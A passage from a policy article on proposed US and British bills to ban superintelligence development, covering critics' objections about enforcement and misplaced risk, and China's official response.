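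RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a conservative attack on the American bill, asks who would enforce a worldwide ban when the Senate has no authority in Papua New Guinea. The bill relies on treaties and export controls. These would be much less effective against China than against Papua New Guinea, which would have to import the chips.

Other opponents think the bans address the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there is no risk of superintelligence and that the risk comes from "the technofascists". Neither bill does much about this fear. Sobel's bill would also bind the British government, but it would probably allow a surveillance system that obeyed its owners and threatened no police force.

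China hasn't proposed a ban either. According to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and President Xi Jinping has said that AI will "always remain under human control". Xi may have meant this as a prediction, in which case he sees little reason to stop, or as a requirement, which would be close to what Burnham wants the G20 to sign.
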